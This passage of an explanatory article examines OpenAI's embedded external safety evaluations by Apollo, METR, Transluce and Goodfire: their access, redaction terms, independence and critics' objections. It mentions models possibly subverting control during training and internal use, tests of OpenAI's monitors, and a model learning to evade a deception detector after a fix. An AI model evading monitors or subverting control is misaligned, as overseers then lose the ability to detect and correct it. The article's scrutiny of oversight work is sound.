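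| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI and the public | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The board's Safety and Security Committee gets the full version, and the public an edited one | Results on released models only |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |

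Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions to answer: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have done it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for proof in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which would tell readers that something was missing but not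 what.

METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. It can sample saved versions of the model and read records of the model's behaviour and of the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two have also tentatively agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors, but haven't settled its scope.

METR's earlier review of how OpenAI assessed the risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models gives some idea of what OpenAI's edits look like. METR (2025) reports making one material edit after OpenAI read the text before publication. It removed a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss whether OpenAI had followed its recommendation to state clear criteria for its risk thresholds. METR says its conclusions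 didn't change, but readers lost some of the evidence on how OpenAI responded to criticism, which is one of the main things they would want from an outside reviewer.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw written reasoning, many transcripts and some of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can also use some of its own tools. Transluce says this isn't comparable to an employee's access.

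Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI has to approve participating staff and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found that a test for deception failed on such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could tell the public only if the failure also showed up on a released model. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused.

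Goodfire's researchers will use the company's own platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. IT之家 reports that they will see internal signals from training and focus on what Goodfire calls model forensics, the search for problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. Unlike the other three assignments, this one is mostly meant to help OpenAI's staff fix their models.

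### Is this employee-level access?

Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that investigators learn what they are missing from employees.

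OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired have also objected. Mowshowitz writes that the company ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety, and that the firings could make other employees afraid to talk. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back. All three are in dispute with their former employer, so their objections call for some caution, but they know better than outsiders how much a visitor to OpenAI gets to see.

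Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices, but he too concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's and doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that none of the assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

The access limits had already become a practical issue by early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Nightingale's view that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive answer. This prediction comes from a group that had criticised the programme from the start, and Apollo's reports will be better evidence.

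### Can a company inspect its own customer?

An inspector has a reason to be lenient with a company it depends on, whether through fees, shares, a possible sale or access.

Transluce has avoided the first of these by refusing payment, and its legal form rules out the next two. But it still depends on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI decides on each request. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but its details remain open. If the first report embarrassed OpenAI, the second assessment could shrink or disappear. Transluce's promise to publish refusals makes such pressure visible, which is probably the best protection for an organisation that needs permission to get in.

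Goodfire is more exposed. OpenAI wanted to buy it a few months before the programme began, and might try again. Press reports on the programme don't say whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". Contract work is legitimate and may well make OpenAI's models safer, but OpenAI presents Goodfire as one of four organisations that independently evaluate it, even though the main readers of Goodfire's findings are OpenAI's own researchers.

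Goodfire's reason for refusing the sale suggests that a company can protect itself by selling to several labs, so that it can afford to lose one. If OpenAI provided a tenth of Goodfire's income, angering it would be a setback, but if it provided nine-tenths, Goodfire could hardly afford to publish anything critical. Owning Goodfire would have given OpenAI even more control, since an owner can tell its employees what to publish. Rival labs would also be reluctant to let an OpenAI subsidiary look inside their models, so staying independent protects Goodfire's sales as well as its credibility.

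This defence depends on having enough customers. The partners in Goodfire's published case studies include a retailer, a hospital system and several scientific groups, but no developer of leading general-purpose models. Only a few companies build such models, so each would be an important customer even if they all signed up. They also share an interest in mild reports on their models. Credit rating agencies had many customers before the 2008 financial crisis, but the issuers of the securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities.

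Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire gives a rival of OpenAI a financial interest in a company that can see OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI evidently considered this acceptable. The stake might even make Goodfire slightly harder for OpenAI to control, but at 2% of one funding round, it is too small to matter much either way.

Goodfire would have a further conflict of interest even if it weren't paid, because it helps fix the models it examines. If it finds a sign of deception in a training run, suggests a change, and then reports that the sign has gone, it is evaluating its own work. The model may only have learned to evade the detector, which is why McGrath wants different tools for training and testing.

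The programme provides some of that separation. Apollo, METR and Transluce work with transcripts, saved models and OpenAI's own tests, so their conclusions shouldn't depend on Goodfire's detectors. It would help if they could examine a model before and after any change Goodfire recommends.

OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, which normally stop an inspector from taking a job at the inspected company for some time afterwards. A rule for individuals wouldn't by itself prevent OpenAI from buying the inspector's employer. The question extends beyond Goodfire. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relays a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security auditor that had worked with it and had also written tools for Anthropic's Claude Code.

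Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that no investigation is truly independent when the company being investigated has the final say on much of what the investigators see. That standard would rule out nearly every assessment of an unreleased model today, because no lab has to give outsiders access. A law could change this by giving inspectors a right of access and paying them from a fund that all the labs pay into. Until then, if inspectors refused to work on the labs' terms, outsiders would know even less.

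Open tools offer a partial check on these arrangements. Goodfire's study of Olmo and its work at OpenAI both look in the training for the causes of bad behaviour. Anyone who doubts the Olmo result can download the data and the model and try again, but only OpenAI can repeat the work done there. Transluce's findings will be partly checkable, because they will concern released models. Outsiders will be able to put similar prompts to those models and read the replies, with or without Docent, but they won't see the internal tests or the raw reasoning that Transluce saw.
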